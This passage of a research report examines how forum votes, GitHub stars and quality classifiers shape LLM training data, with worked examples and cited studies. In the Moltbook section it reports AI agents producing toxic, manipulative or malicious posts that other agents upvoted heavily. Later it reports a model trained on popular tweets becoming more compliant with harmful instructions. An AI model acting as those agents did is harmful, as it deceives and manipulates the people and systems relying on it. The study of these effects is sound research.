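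Goyal and colleagues could not vary votes or wording, so some of these links may exist because better comments attract both upvotes and selection. Still, the pattern suggests that filtering a corpus from similar forums by score would keep more text that sounds like official advice and less that begins "when this happened to me". Neither style is necessarily more accurate, but readers of the second can see that the evidence is one person's experience.

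Reddit Answers then removes most of the rest of that signal. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 percent of the words in the comments it quoted, but only 0.06 percent of those in its replies. The original votes still affect a model trained on such replies, even though the replies have no scores.

### When the voters are AI agents

Votes can measure the quality of a text only if voters have read it and formed an opinion. This assumption fails almost completely on Moltbook, a social network where all the participants are AI agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first weeks.

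Almost all comments (97.3 percent) had no upvotes, and together the comments received only 1,084 downvotes. Among posts, length had a correlation of 0.063 with upvotes, so it explained about 0.4 percent of the variation. Links were even less related to votes. The number of comments correlated more strongly with upvotes, at 0.317, but Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to visibility, since upvoted posts appear higher in the feed and attract more replies.

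Length and links are poor measures of quality, so these correlations alone don't prove that the votes were meaningless. Stronger evidence is that the ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

The agents' instructions explain much of this. Every 30 minutes, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it. A separate file recommended upvoting good posts, but voting wasn't on the checklist until a redesign around March 1, 2026. Afterwards, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. This small increase was measured over only four days, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly during those days.

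A score of 0 on Moltbook therefore usually means that no agent voted, which is no reason to discard the text. Human forums may face a similar problem as more people let agents read and vote for them. If thousands of agents run on the same model with the same instructions, a score of 500 could be one opinion counted 500 times.

### Votes for sale

The errors described so far involve no deception, but people can also buy votes. If a filter uses a fixed threshold, they can work out how many they need. GitHub's equivalent of an upvote is a star, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. A project with 40 genuine stars needs 60 fake ones to reach a threshold of 100.

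*4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) looked for accounts that did little except give stars, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at around the same time. Most of the suspected fake stars promoted short-lived projects containing malware. Some ordinary projects also seem to have bought stars to attract users, but the benefit lasted less than two months.

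Purchased stars, like the voting rings on Stack Overflow, leave traces in when the votes were cast and who cast them. A total omits both, so a developer who has only the star count can't tell 100 interested programmers from 100 rented accounts. With dated records, they can look for sudden bursts of stars from accounts that have done nothing else.

Filtering by popularity can also make it harder to tell what popularity measures. *The Role of Data Filtering in Open Source Software Ranking and Selection* (2024) uses a random sample of more than 100,000 GitHub projects. Across the whole sample, projects with more commits (saved changes) tended to have more stars, but among projects with at least ten authors, those with more commits tended to have fewer stars. Someone who studied only the larger projects would have got the direction of the overall relationship wrong. Any test of a vote score should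 therefore use text sampled before filtering.

### Correcting a score

The simplest correction is to divide upvotes by views, which puts answer B ahead of answer A. But it also rewards posts that hardly anyone has seen. An answer with one upvote from three views has a rate of 33 percent, which could easily be luck.

A developer can reduce this problem by mixing each answer's record with the forum's average. If the average upvote rate is 2 percent, adding 100 imaginary views and 2 imaginary upvotes to every answer gives

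(upvotes + 2)/(views + 100).

| Answer | Views | Upvotes | Upvote rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2.0% |
| B | 200 | 10 | 5% | 4.0% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 33% | 2.9% |

B now comes first, and C needs more votes to overtake it. Using 100 imaginary views is a judgement about how much evidence should outweigh the average. Values of 50 and 200 are also worth trying, to see whether the selection changes much.

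View counts are often missing or misleading. Stack Overflow counts views of a whole thread, so every answer in it appears to have the same number. If a thread has 10,000 views and 9,000 came before an answer was posted, dividing by 10,000 makes that answer's upvote rate look ten times too low. Stoddard's model can estimate exposure from positions on the page, but it needs repeated snapshots of the site, which a single archive doesn't provide.

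Comparing answers within one thread avoids some of these difficulties. The answers respond to the same question, so a difference in score can't arise because one question was more popular than another. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built training pairs this way from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, each with at least one pair of answers in which one had 30 percent more upvotes than the other.

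They also gave more weight to larger ratios, using

log(upvotes of the better answer / upvotes of the worse answer),

to base 10. Scores of 20 and 10 give 0.3, as do scores of 200 and 100, while 100 and 10 give 1. This partly corrects for busy threads, where the gaps in votes are larger simply because more people voted. It doesn't correct for one answer having arrived two days before the other.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of pairs of Reddit comments, and includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. The earlier comment had more time to collect votes, so if it scored lower anyway, readers probably liked it less. Suppose a thread has comments from 10:00, 10:30 and 14:00, with scores of 5, 40 and 12. The dataset would include the second comment as better than the first, and the third as better than the first. It would leave out the pair of the second and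 third, because the second's higher score might be due to its extra time.

In the boiler example, the rule would discard the pair in which the plumber's early answer has 21 votes and the engineer's late one has 2, so a model would not learn from it that either answer was better. A drawback of the rule is that a comment that was both first and best can never appear as the winner of a pair. The rule also doesn't remove every advantage of timing. If a thread reaches Reddit's front page at 13:30, a comment posted at 14:00 may get more views than all the earlier ones.

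None of these corrections makes votes a test of accuracy. Dividing an answer's score by its views gives a fairer measure of how much readers liked it, but they may have liked it a great deal even if its code is insecure.

### A model trained only on upvotes

Rosset and colleagues also trained a preference model using upvotes as the only guide. A preference model scores an answer to a given question, and developers can use it to decide which replies an assistant should learn to give.

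To test the model, the team wrote 500 difficult research questions and had several AI systems answer them. At least three people compared each pair of answers, and the team checked how often the model preferred the same answer as the majority. The model trained on upvotes alone agreed with the majority 38.3 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A version also trained on pairs designed to teach qualities such as relevance, truthfulness and use of evidence agreed 66.8 percent of the time.

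People preferred GPT-4's answers to the older ChatGPT's in 94 percent of comparisons, but the upvote model agreed with their judgements only 28 percent of the time. Random guessing would agree about 50 percent of the time, so the model was often wrong in a consistent direction.

This doesn't mean that Stack Exchange voters judge answers worse than chance, because the model learned from answers written by people and was tested only on answers from AI systems. Features that go with upvotes on a forum, perhaps a brief and informal style, may have counted against the longer, more thorough answers that the judges preferred. Rosset and colleagues attribute the result to differences in style, noise in the votes and a lack of irrelevant answers to learn from. Adding irrelevant answers made the model much better at picking out the top-voted human answer, but its agreement with people on the AI answers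 fell to 34.2 percent. A model can therefore get better at predicting votes without getting better at judging the text a developer wants to use it on.

### Checks to run on a sample

A developer can find out what scores measure on a particular site by having people check a few hundred posts. The sample should come from the unfiltered archive and cover every range of scores, including 0 and below. The checkers need to know the subject, and they shouldn't see the score, the author's reputation or the accept mark. It helps to ask them separately whether each answer was right when written and whether it is right now, because answers that were always wrong need a different remedy from answers that have gone out of date. They should run any code and also look for faults that running it won't reveal.

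The simplest check is to compare the share of correct answers at each score level. With 100 answers per level, about two thirds of them correct, the margin of error on the difference between two levels is around 13 percentage points, so only a large gap will be visible. With 400 per level, it is about 7 points.

Comparing two answers from the same thread usually gives a clearer result for the same amount of work. The checkers decide which answer is more accurate, and the developer counts how often the more accurate answer also has the higher score. If votes are unrelated to accuracy, this will happen about half the time. With 200 pairs, a result above 57 percent would be unlikely to occur by chance. Repeating the count for pairs posted within an hour of each other shows whether the result depends on one answer being posted much earlier.

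It also matters what the filter would discard. Suppose that 600 of an archive's 2,000 answers pass a threshold, and 80 percent of them are correct, compared with 70 percent of the rest. The filter raises accuracy from 73 to 80 percent, but it discards 980 of the 1,460 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much text the developer can spare.

Some checks need no experts. If most posts have no votes at all, a score threshold will mainly select posts that more people saw. If downvotes are extremely rare, a bad post can't be told from an ignored one by its low score. Plotting votes by date can reveal bursts of purchased votes, as well as answers that stopped getting upvotes years ago. Searching the comments for words like "deprecated" is an easy way to find obsolete answers, although a quarter of the answers that Zhang and colleagues checked after such a search were false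 alarms.

A developer should break the results down by topic before setting a score threshold for the whole site. If the higher-scoring answer is more accurate in 75 percent of pairs about spreadsheet formulas but only 50 percent of pairs about encryption, a score filter makes sense for the spreadsheet answers. For encryption, the developer would do better to spend the money on a security specialist or a program that checks the code.

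## Finding where votes and rewarded text enter a corpus

The vote thresholds in published data recipes are low, usually 2 to 5. A developer can find them by searching a recipe for words such as "score", "votes", "karma" and "stars". In recent corpora, these thresholds apply to only a small part of the text. Votes influence much more of it indirectly, through classifiers trained on popular Reddit answers and used to rank pages that have no votes.

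### Vote thresholds from WebText to OLMo 2

OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A page qualified if the post linking to it had at least 3 karma. Reddit automatically counts one upvote from the person who posts a link, so two more were enough. People were voting on the link, perhaps because the page was useful or its headline was funny. Most of the people who wrote these pages were writing for other sites and had no interest in Reddit's points, so the votes affected which pages entered WebText but probably had little effect on what people wrote.

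Meta used votes differently for its first LLaMA model, in 2023. It took the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites and sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score, so the top-scoring answer always came right after the question. A model trained on these pages learns to follow a question with the kind of answer that wins votes, even though the corpus also includes the lower-scoring answers.

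*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus that includes Reddit posts themselves, written between December 2005 and March 2023. The team dropped comments with a vote score below 3 and comments shorter than 500 characters (roughly 80 or 90 words). Posts that open a discussion looked better on inspection, so their minimum length was 400 characters. The team also excluded posts that their authors had deleted or moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums. The remaining Reddit text came to about 89 billion tokens, or 3 percent of the corpus.

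The team adopted the vote rule because low scores are more common among comments that are buried deep in a thread or likely to set off emotional arguments, not because of concerns about accuracy. The rule therefore removes overlooked comments along with disliked ones.

Dolma also separates replies from the questions that prompted them. Soldaini and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on three versions of the Reddit data: whole threads, partial threads, and every post as its own document. The separate posts gave the best test results, possibly because the formatting needed to join a thread is unnatural. In the final corpus, a reply such as "that only works on a sealed system" may therefore appear without the text that explains what "that" was.

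The rules for OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the makers of Olmo 3, are stricter. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, took the Stack Exchange archive of September 30, 2024, kept only questions with an accepted answer, and then removed pairs where the question had fewer than 3 votes or the answer fewer than 5. They set aside the remaining 2.48 million documents, or 1.26 billion tokens, for midtraining. They joined each question to its answer with blank lines and left the votes out of the text.

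Under these rules, the plumber's accepted answer about the leaking boiler, which scored 21, would enter the corpus as long as the question had 3 votes, but the heating engineer's answer, which scored 2, would not. Dolma's rules would also exclude the engineer's answer, and might exclude the plumber's if its five steps took up fewer than 500 characters.

It is hard to tell whether OLMo 2's vote rules improved the model. In the trials that included the Stack Exchange answers selected by these rules, Walsh and colleagues added them together with a collection of instruction examples more than ten times as large. A better test would compare the selected answers with the same number chosen at random from Stack Exchange.

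Both corpora also filter code by GitHub stars. OLMo 2 excludes projects with fewer than 2 stars, a minimum that a programmer could reach by asking two friends, without buying stars.

### How one Reddit forum helps to rank the web

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a quality classifier that has influenced far more text than any of these thresholds. The classifier was built to choose the best pages from a very large crawl. Its training set contained 400,000 documents, half "good" examples and half ordinary web pages picked at random.

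OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by AI models, supplied 100,000 of the good examples. The rest came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers paired each question with its top-scoring answer, choosing the longest if there was a tie. They used a thread only if the question scored at least 0, the best answer scored at least 5, and there were at least three comments.

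They then ran the classifier over the crawl and kept the top 10 percent of pages. To test whether other sets of good examples would work better, they repeated the process with each set and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection of pages. The first score below covers 22 tasks, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. The second is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25.

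| Good examples | Score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

OpenWebText2 is an imitation of WebText, so Reddit votes selected its pages too, yet it came last on the 22 tasks. Passing a Reddit vote is evidently not enough to make a text a useful example. The winning set probably did well because it consists of questions and answers, like many of the tests. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Reddit and how much from OpenHermes.

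It also doesn't show how much the votes mattered within the forum. The bad examples were random web pages, so the classifier could do well just by learning how a forum explanation differs from a shop page or a news report. It would have had to learn what the forum's voters prefer if the bad examples had been low-scoring answers from Explain Like I'm Five. The choice of forum may therefore have affected the selection more than the choice of top answers. A developer could check by retraining the classifier with randomly chosen answers from the same forum in place of the top ones and counting how many selected pages change.

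*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) calculates how much individual words raise or lower the score that the classifier gives a page. The words that raise it most include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:", "assistant." and "ELI5", the forum's abbreviated name. Those that lower it most include "Comment", "Posted", "Re:" and "2012". Text that reads like a forum answer thus scores higher, but the labels and dates that surround answers on a forum page lower the score. How thoroughly a developer removes those labels before scoring could affect which forum pages are kept.

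The same work compared the sites in the classifier's selection with those in a random sample of the crawl. Reddit wasn't among the top 15 sites in the random sample, so it supplied at most about 0.06 percent of that text. It supplied 0.53 percent of the classifier's selection, a share at least eight times as large. Physics Forums, Slashdot, Stack Overflow and several other Stack Exchange sites were also in the selection's top 15. All these sites reward contributors in their own ways, so the classifier brings in more rewarded text even though it has no access to the points.

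In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the classifier kept too little text about code. Models trained on its selection did worse at programming than models trained on pages chosen for variety.

### How far the classifier has spread

About 95 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining text, or 3.71 trillion tokens, came from the DataComp-LM selection. That is nearly 3,000 times as many tokens as in the Stack Exchange set with the vote thresholds. A reader who looked only for explicit vote rules would miss almost all of the text that Reddit's voters helped to select.

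Neither OLMo 2's pretraining mix nor Olmo 3's contains a separate Reddit or Stack Exchange archive. One reason may be that such archives are less useful when a good classifier has selected the web text. In a DataComp-LM trial with 1-billion-parameter models, replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, academic papers and code raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text came from C4, an older and more lightly filtered corpus. The same change lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9 when the classifier had selected the web text. The trial added all five sources at once, so Stack Exchange might have helped on its own.

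*GneissWeb* (2025) combines DataComp-LM's classifier with a second one that scores educational value. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes an Nvidia corpus also built with several classifiers. One based on DataComp-LM's and one that scores educational value shared only 368 of their top 1,000 sites. Using both reduces the influence of any single forum, but a page can still get in because it resembles a popular Reddit answer.

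Researchers were still using the DataComp-LM classifier in October 2026. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) applies it with nine others and warns that "quality" there means how useful a classifier predicts a page will be for pretraining. That prediction is only a rough guide to test results and does not directly measure whether the page is any good.

### One web page through the classifier

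The classifier is a small program that does not follow the meaning of a page. It splits the page into single words and pairs of neighboring words, each of which has a weight learned from the examples. If m is the average of these weights plus a constant, the page's score is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page belongs with the good examples. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *OLMo-Detect* that a page needed a score of only about 0.018 to enter the DataComp-LM selection, which corresponds to an m of about −4. A page with such a low score can still reach the top 10 percent because most other pages score even lower.

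Suppose a heating company has a short page headed "Boiler pressure information". It contains 200 words and word pairs with an average weight, m, of −4.2, which gives a score of 0.015, just below the cut-off. The company changes the heading to "Why does my boiler lose pressure?", starts the first paragraph with "Answer:" and deletes a line that reads "Posted in 2012. 3 Comments". If these edits raise the sum of the weights by 60, m rises by 0.3 to −3.9. The score becomes 0.020, and the page passes the cut-off.

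The advice on the page is the same as before. If the advice is to open a valve that should be closed, correcting it would change one word and hardly affect the score.

On a page ten times as long, the same edits would raise the average by only 0.03, and the page would still miss the cut-off. A few typical words can therefore raise the average of a short page more than that of a long one. This may partly explain why the pages selected in *Predictive Data Selection* averaged about 2,500 characters, compared with 3,500 in the whole crawl. However, forum answers are also short, and the classifier may have learned to prefer text like them.

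Olmo 3 uses the same kind of program with more examples. Its examples of good text again include OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five, but also WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and UltraChat, a collection of AI-generated conversations. The style of chat assistants therefore now influences the corpus alongside the forum's votes.

The Olmo 3 team also changed how pages are compared. It first sorted them into 24 topics and then divided each topic into 20 equal tiers by score, so the boiler page would be compared only with other pages about the home. This protects subjects whose pages rarely read like answers to questions, which could lose nearly all their pages under a single cut-off for the whole web.

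### Votes as preference labels

Votes can also enter during post-training, when developers use them to label one answer as better than another. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of

log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number,

plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers whose votes came to less than zero scored −1. The researchers then picked two answers to the same question with different scores and trained a preference model to rate the higher-scoring one as better. They made 5.8 million training pairs in this way.

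Because the score is logarithmic, doubling an answer's votes adds about one point, roughly as much as acceptance does. Rounding removes small differences. Answers with 22 to 44 upvotes all score 5 before any point for acceptance, so two of them can't form a pair unless exactly one was accepted. This is sensible because a gap of a few votes between two popular answers may well be luck.

If we treat the boiler answers' vote scores as their upvotes, the plumber's 21 votes give 4 points, and acceptance raises this to 5. The engineer's 2 votes give 2 points. The answers form a pair, with the plumber's marked as better. Unlike the Stanford dataset's rule, the formula ignores the two days between the answers.

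For Reddit, the researchers paired comment chains that were identical except for the last comment, and marked the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They drew the pairs from a list of forums they considered good, again including Explain Like I'm Five.

The researchers trained the model on all these pairs as a warm-up, then on a much smaller set of comparisons for the task they cared about. The warm-up helped, and it helped more when the model learned to label each answer "good" or "bad" instead of putting two answers in order. With the simpler labels, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher on average after 500 further training pairs, and about 2 points higher after 5,000. The researchers suggested that a detailed ranking may conflict with the next task, so the model has to unlearn it.

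This fits the poor results that Rosset and colleagues got from upvotes alone. Votes seem safer to use in a first stage of training that later stages can correct. A developer with no other labels for those later stages should be more cautious.

### The changing supply of forum text

Readers' comments also appear on news sites and blogs, where they enter a corpus only if the whole page passes its filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 5.5 percent of web pages with comments pass the filters for Olmo 3's corpus. The rate is low partly because the filters remove non-English pages, so it doesn't show that they remove pages with comments more often than other pages.

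Forum archives have become harder to replace, and developers who rely on free ones are increasingly working with old posts. Dolma's Reddit posts came from Pushshift, an independent archive, and stop in March 2023, a few weeks before Reddit restricted Pushshift's access. The DataComp-LM crawl stops earlier, at the end of 2022, because its developers wanted to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. The Olmo 3 team brought Reddit text back for midtraining, rewritten as quiz questions.

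Stack Overflow users are also writing much less, asking fewer than 10,000 questions in December 2025, compared with around 200,000 a month in 2014. A fixed vote threshold makes this decline worse for a corpus, because a less active site also has fewer voters. If 2 percent of readers upvote an answer and nobody downvotes it, the answer needs 250 readers to reach OLMo 2's minimum of 5. A good answer that might have had that many readers within a week in 2014 may never get them now.

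Shi and colleagues collected 430 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Overflow and its mathematics counterpart that had narrowly missed OLMo 2's thresholds. The pairs' average date was March 2015. This is only a rough guide to the age of voted-on text, because the sample is small and leaves out text that overlaps heavily with the corpus. But a developer who wants answers about current software should probably set a lower threshold for recent posts, or compare each answer only with others from the same year.

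Companies can still buy newer text. Reddit announced licensing agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024. When it filed to go public that year, it valued its data-licensing contracts at a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years. Google and OpenAI both get access to Reddit's data interface, which supplies structured posts, so they can probably get votes along with the text. A developer using a public crawl often gets only the text. Reddit's decision to hide more posts from logged-out visitors is likely to widen this gap.

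### What closed laboratories do not disclose

A licensing agreement shows that a company can obtain Reddit posts, but not whether it used them in pretraining or only to look up answers, what vote threshold it applied, or how often it repeated the popular posts. Soldaini and colleagues surveyed published practice and found that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. Companies that let others download their models were often no more open about the data. Meta, for example, described the sources for the first LLaMA but didn't describe those for Llama 2 in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the corpus.

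Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps by testing the models. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods of working out whether a model had trained on a particular text. They used OLMo 2 because its training data is public, which let them check the results. Given one text from the corpus and one from outside it, the best methods picked the one from the corpus about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These methods need the probability that a model assigns to each token, which companies don't always provide. Even a perfect method wouldn't reveal whether the developer had chosen an answer for its votes.

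## Predicting what a model will learn from rewarded text

A reward scheme can transform a website without changing a language model. It affects the model only if the reward changes the text, the change survives filtering, the model learns it, and post-training leaves it in place. Knowing that rewarded text entered a corpus is therefore not enough to predict its effect.

An invented example shows how much a reward's effect can shrink between the platform and the model's output. Suppose a badge raises the share of a forum's answers that contain no caveats from 50 to 60 percent, and a filter keeps answers with and without caveats at the same rate. If the forum supplies 3 percent of the corpus's text on its subject, the overall share without caveats rises by only 0.3 percentage points. But a model predicts each token from the text before it, so its output depends more on training text that resembles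 the prompt. For a prompt that reads like a forum question, the forum might supply 80 percent of the similar text, and the share without caveats in that text would rise by 8 points. If post-training removes three quarters of that increase, 2 points remain.

The filter can matter more than the badge. Suppose it keeps answers without caveats twice as often as answers with them. Answers without caveats then make up 67 percent of the filtered text before the badge and 75 percent after it. Their share of the unfiltered forum before the badge is 50 percent, so the filter accounts for 17 points of the rise and the badge for 8. Someone who compared the finished corpus with the forum before the badge might attribute all 25 points to the badge.

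Field experiments give direct evidence that rewards change how much people write and in what style, but they rarely cover accuracy. Published recipes give direct evidence of how text is filtered, but not of whether a reward had altered the text that passed. The evidence below for the last two steps comes from experiments with invented facts, with tweets, and with saved copies of models from different stages of training. The researchers didn't vary a reward scheme in any of these experiments, so each supports only part of the chain.

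Researchers could test the effect of a site's rewards directly by training one model on the site's text from before a change in those rewards, and another on the same amount of text from after it. GitHub's removal of its streak counters in May 2016 would be a suitable case. Programmers' tools and subjects also change over time, so researchers would need a difference-in-differences comparison with two more models, trained on text from the same two periods on a site whose rules stayed the same.

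### Common errors and rare corrections

The loss that developers use in pretraining is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose a question appears many times in the training text, followed n1 times by a wrong answer and n2 times by the right one. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of p, its total loss on these answers is

−n1·log(p) − n2·log(1 − p).

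The loss is lowest where n1/p = n2/(1 − p), which gives

p = n1/(n1 + n2).

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of copies in the training data, so p changes directly when a filter drops an answer or a rule repeats it.

In a hypothetical case based on the insecure code described earlier, programmers keep asking why their programs can't connect to a server. Forty answers recommend turning off the certificate check, and these typically have dozens of upvotes. Ten answers explain how to add the server's certificate to a trusted list, which fixes the error safely, but most of these were posted late and have few votes. A developer drops every answer with a score below 5, then adds a security manual page with the safe advice. A quality classifier rates the page so highly that seven copies enter the corpus.

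| Training text | Copies of the popular answer | Copies of the correction | Best probability for the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole forum | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| After the score filter | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| With the security manual | 30 | 9 | 77% |

The manual raises the probability of the correction from 6 to 23 percent, but this may not show in the model's replies. If the developer sets the model to always choose the most probable answer, it will recommend turning off the check in all three cases. If the model instead picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, about one reply in four will contain the correction.

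The best prediction also depends on how the question is worded. Suppose that 8 of the forum's 10 corrections, but only 2 of its 40 popular answers, follow questions that mention a server handling payments. The best prediction then gives the correction a probability of 80 percent for those questions and 5 percent for all others. A model can therefore learn both answers, and a developer who tests it with a single question will find only one of them.

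Where the correction appears on the page also affects what a model learns. If it is a reply below the popular answer, a model trained on whole threads learns to predict the mistake first and the correction afterwards. Someone who asks the model a question may read only as far as the mistake. Splitting threads into separate posts, as in Dolma, removes this order.

These calculations are better for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Removing near copies might reduce 40 almost identical pieces of code to a handful, while 40 explanations in different words would all remain. A model also learns from related text, so if its training data includes a lot about forged certificates elsewhere, it may give the correction a higher probability than we would predict by counting answers to this one question.

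In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of how far models imitate human falsehoods. The test is now mainly of historical interest because its questions are public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

### Learning which sources to rely on

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a model can learn more from statements that resemble those of a source that was reliable in the past. Counting copies doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a model learns equally from every source.

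They used a database of famous people and replaced each person's name with an invented alias. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", and a separate document might pair the question of what xyz did with the answer "Queen". Each definition had one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers in the other documents, while those with the other tag never did. The team trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on this mixture.

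The team then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions or answers. When they asked about the new aliases, the model gave more correct answers for those defined with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases. Since the tags were random, the model could only have learned the difference between them from the first round of training.

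A developer watching the training loss would have missed this effect, because the loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags. The effect grew when the tags were a more reliable sign of whether a definition was correct. When the tags were highly reliable but not perfect, the model relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true definitions with the bad one. The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

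The results were less clear when the team asked directly for the name behind an alias. On this test, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. This suggests that the model had learned to discount the bad source, but not that it gave extra weight to the good one. The team could not explain the result, although the reliable tag again did better when they combined the two rounds of training. The effect also depended on word order, and on the same test it disappeared when the name came before the alias.

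Whether this happens with forum text depends partly on how clearly the text identifies its source. A random tag at the start of every statement is much clearer than the traces a forum leaves in its text. OLMo 2's Stack Exchange documents leave out the votes, so a model could not use them as a tag, but it might still identify the site by its layout or vocabulary. If a site's name or its accept marks stay in the text, a model has a more obvious signal.

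"Reliable" in this experiment also means that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. If most pages on a subject repeat the same mistake, a forum that repeats it will look more reliable than one that corrects it. Random tags are very different from real websites, but the result with false definitions suggests that a model might be more likely to accept a forum's bad advice about encryption if the forum is nearly always right about spreadsheets.

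Newer work on source preferences mostly concerns text that a model reads while answering, which matters for search features such as Reddit Answers. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. One method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences. Because the repetition was in the prompt, the experiment can't show how many repetitions in a training corpus would outweigh a trusted source.

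### Training on popular tweets

A model can also pick up habits from its training text, such as giving short answers or leaving out the reasoning. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether popular tweets encourage bad habits.

The researchers selected two extreme groups from a million public tweets. Tweets in the "junk" group had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Those in the control group had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Each group came to about 1.22 million tokens. The researchers continued training four finished chat models on one group or a mixture of the two, going through the tweets three times. They then trained every model on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

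The table gives the results of two tests, each scored from 0 to 100. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and here the models had to reason step by step before answering. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

| Model | ARC, no tweets | ARC, long unpopular tweets | ARC, short popular tweets | RULER, no tweets | RULER, long unpopular tweets | RULER, short popular tweets |
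|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

All four models did worse after training on the short popular tweets than after training on the long unpopular ones. The gap on ARC was 14.9 points for Llama 3 8B, the source of the headline result, and between 3.9 and 6.7 points for the other three.

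*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, the conference submission that was the first version of the work, reports a larger drop for Llama 3 8B, from 74.9 to 57.2. Its control group could include long tweets with up to 500 reactions. When the team restricted the group to tweets with no reactions, the control score fell to 72.1. The later version also corrects the date of the tweets from 2010 to 2021 through 2023.

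A small share of junk, meaning short popular tweets, did little harm. Llama 3 8B's ARC score was 72.1 with no junk in the mixture, 71.2 with 20 percent, 69.3 with 50 percent, 64.1 with 80 percent and 57.2 with 100 percent. Nearly half of the drop came from removing the last fifth of the longer tweets. On RULER, a 20 percent share of junk made no difference.

Llama 3 8B also became more willing to follow harmful instructions. Its risk score on one safety test was 61.4 without any tweets, 68.0 after the long unpopular ones and 88.8 after the short popular ones. Xing and colleagues also report changes in "personality", but these were inconsistent. On a questionnaire about imagined situations, Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score was 2.2 without any tweets, 39.7 after the long unpopular ones and 75.7 after the short popular ones. Qwen2.5 7B's score never rose above 2.6, so developers shouldn't expect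 popular text to affect every model's personality in the same way.

### Popularity or length?

In the main comparison, the junk tweets were shorter and more popular than the control tweets, so either property could explain the results. Xing and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, selecting tweets by one property at a time.

| Difference between the two groups of tweets | Change on ARC with reasoning | Change on RULER |
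|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 |

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, the popularity of the training tweets affected models' reasoning more than tweet length did, while length had more effect on how the models handled long texts. The correlation between length and popularity was only 0.076, so the popular tweets were not simply the shorter ones.

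The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. After training on tweets selected only for being short, Llama 3 8B answered 402 ARC questions wrongly and skipped the reasoning entirely in about 30 percent of those answers (roughly 120). After training on tweets that were both short and popular, it answered 501 wrongly and skipped the reasoning in about 75 percent (roughly 375). The tweets' brevity alone doesn't explain why the second model so often went straight to an answer.

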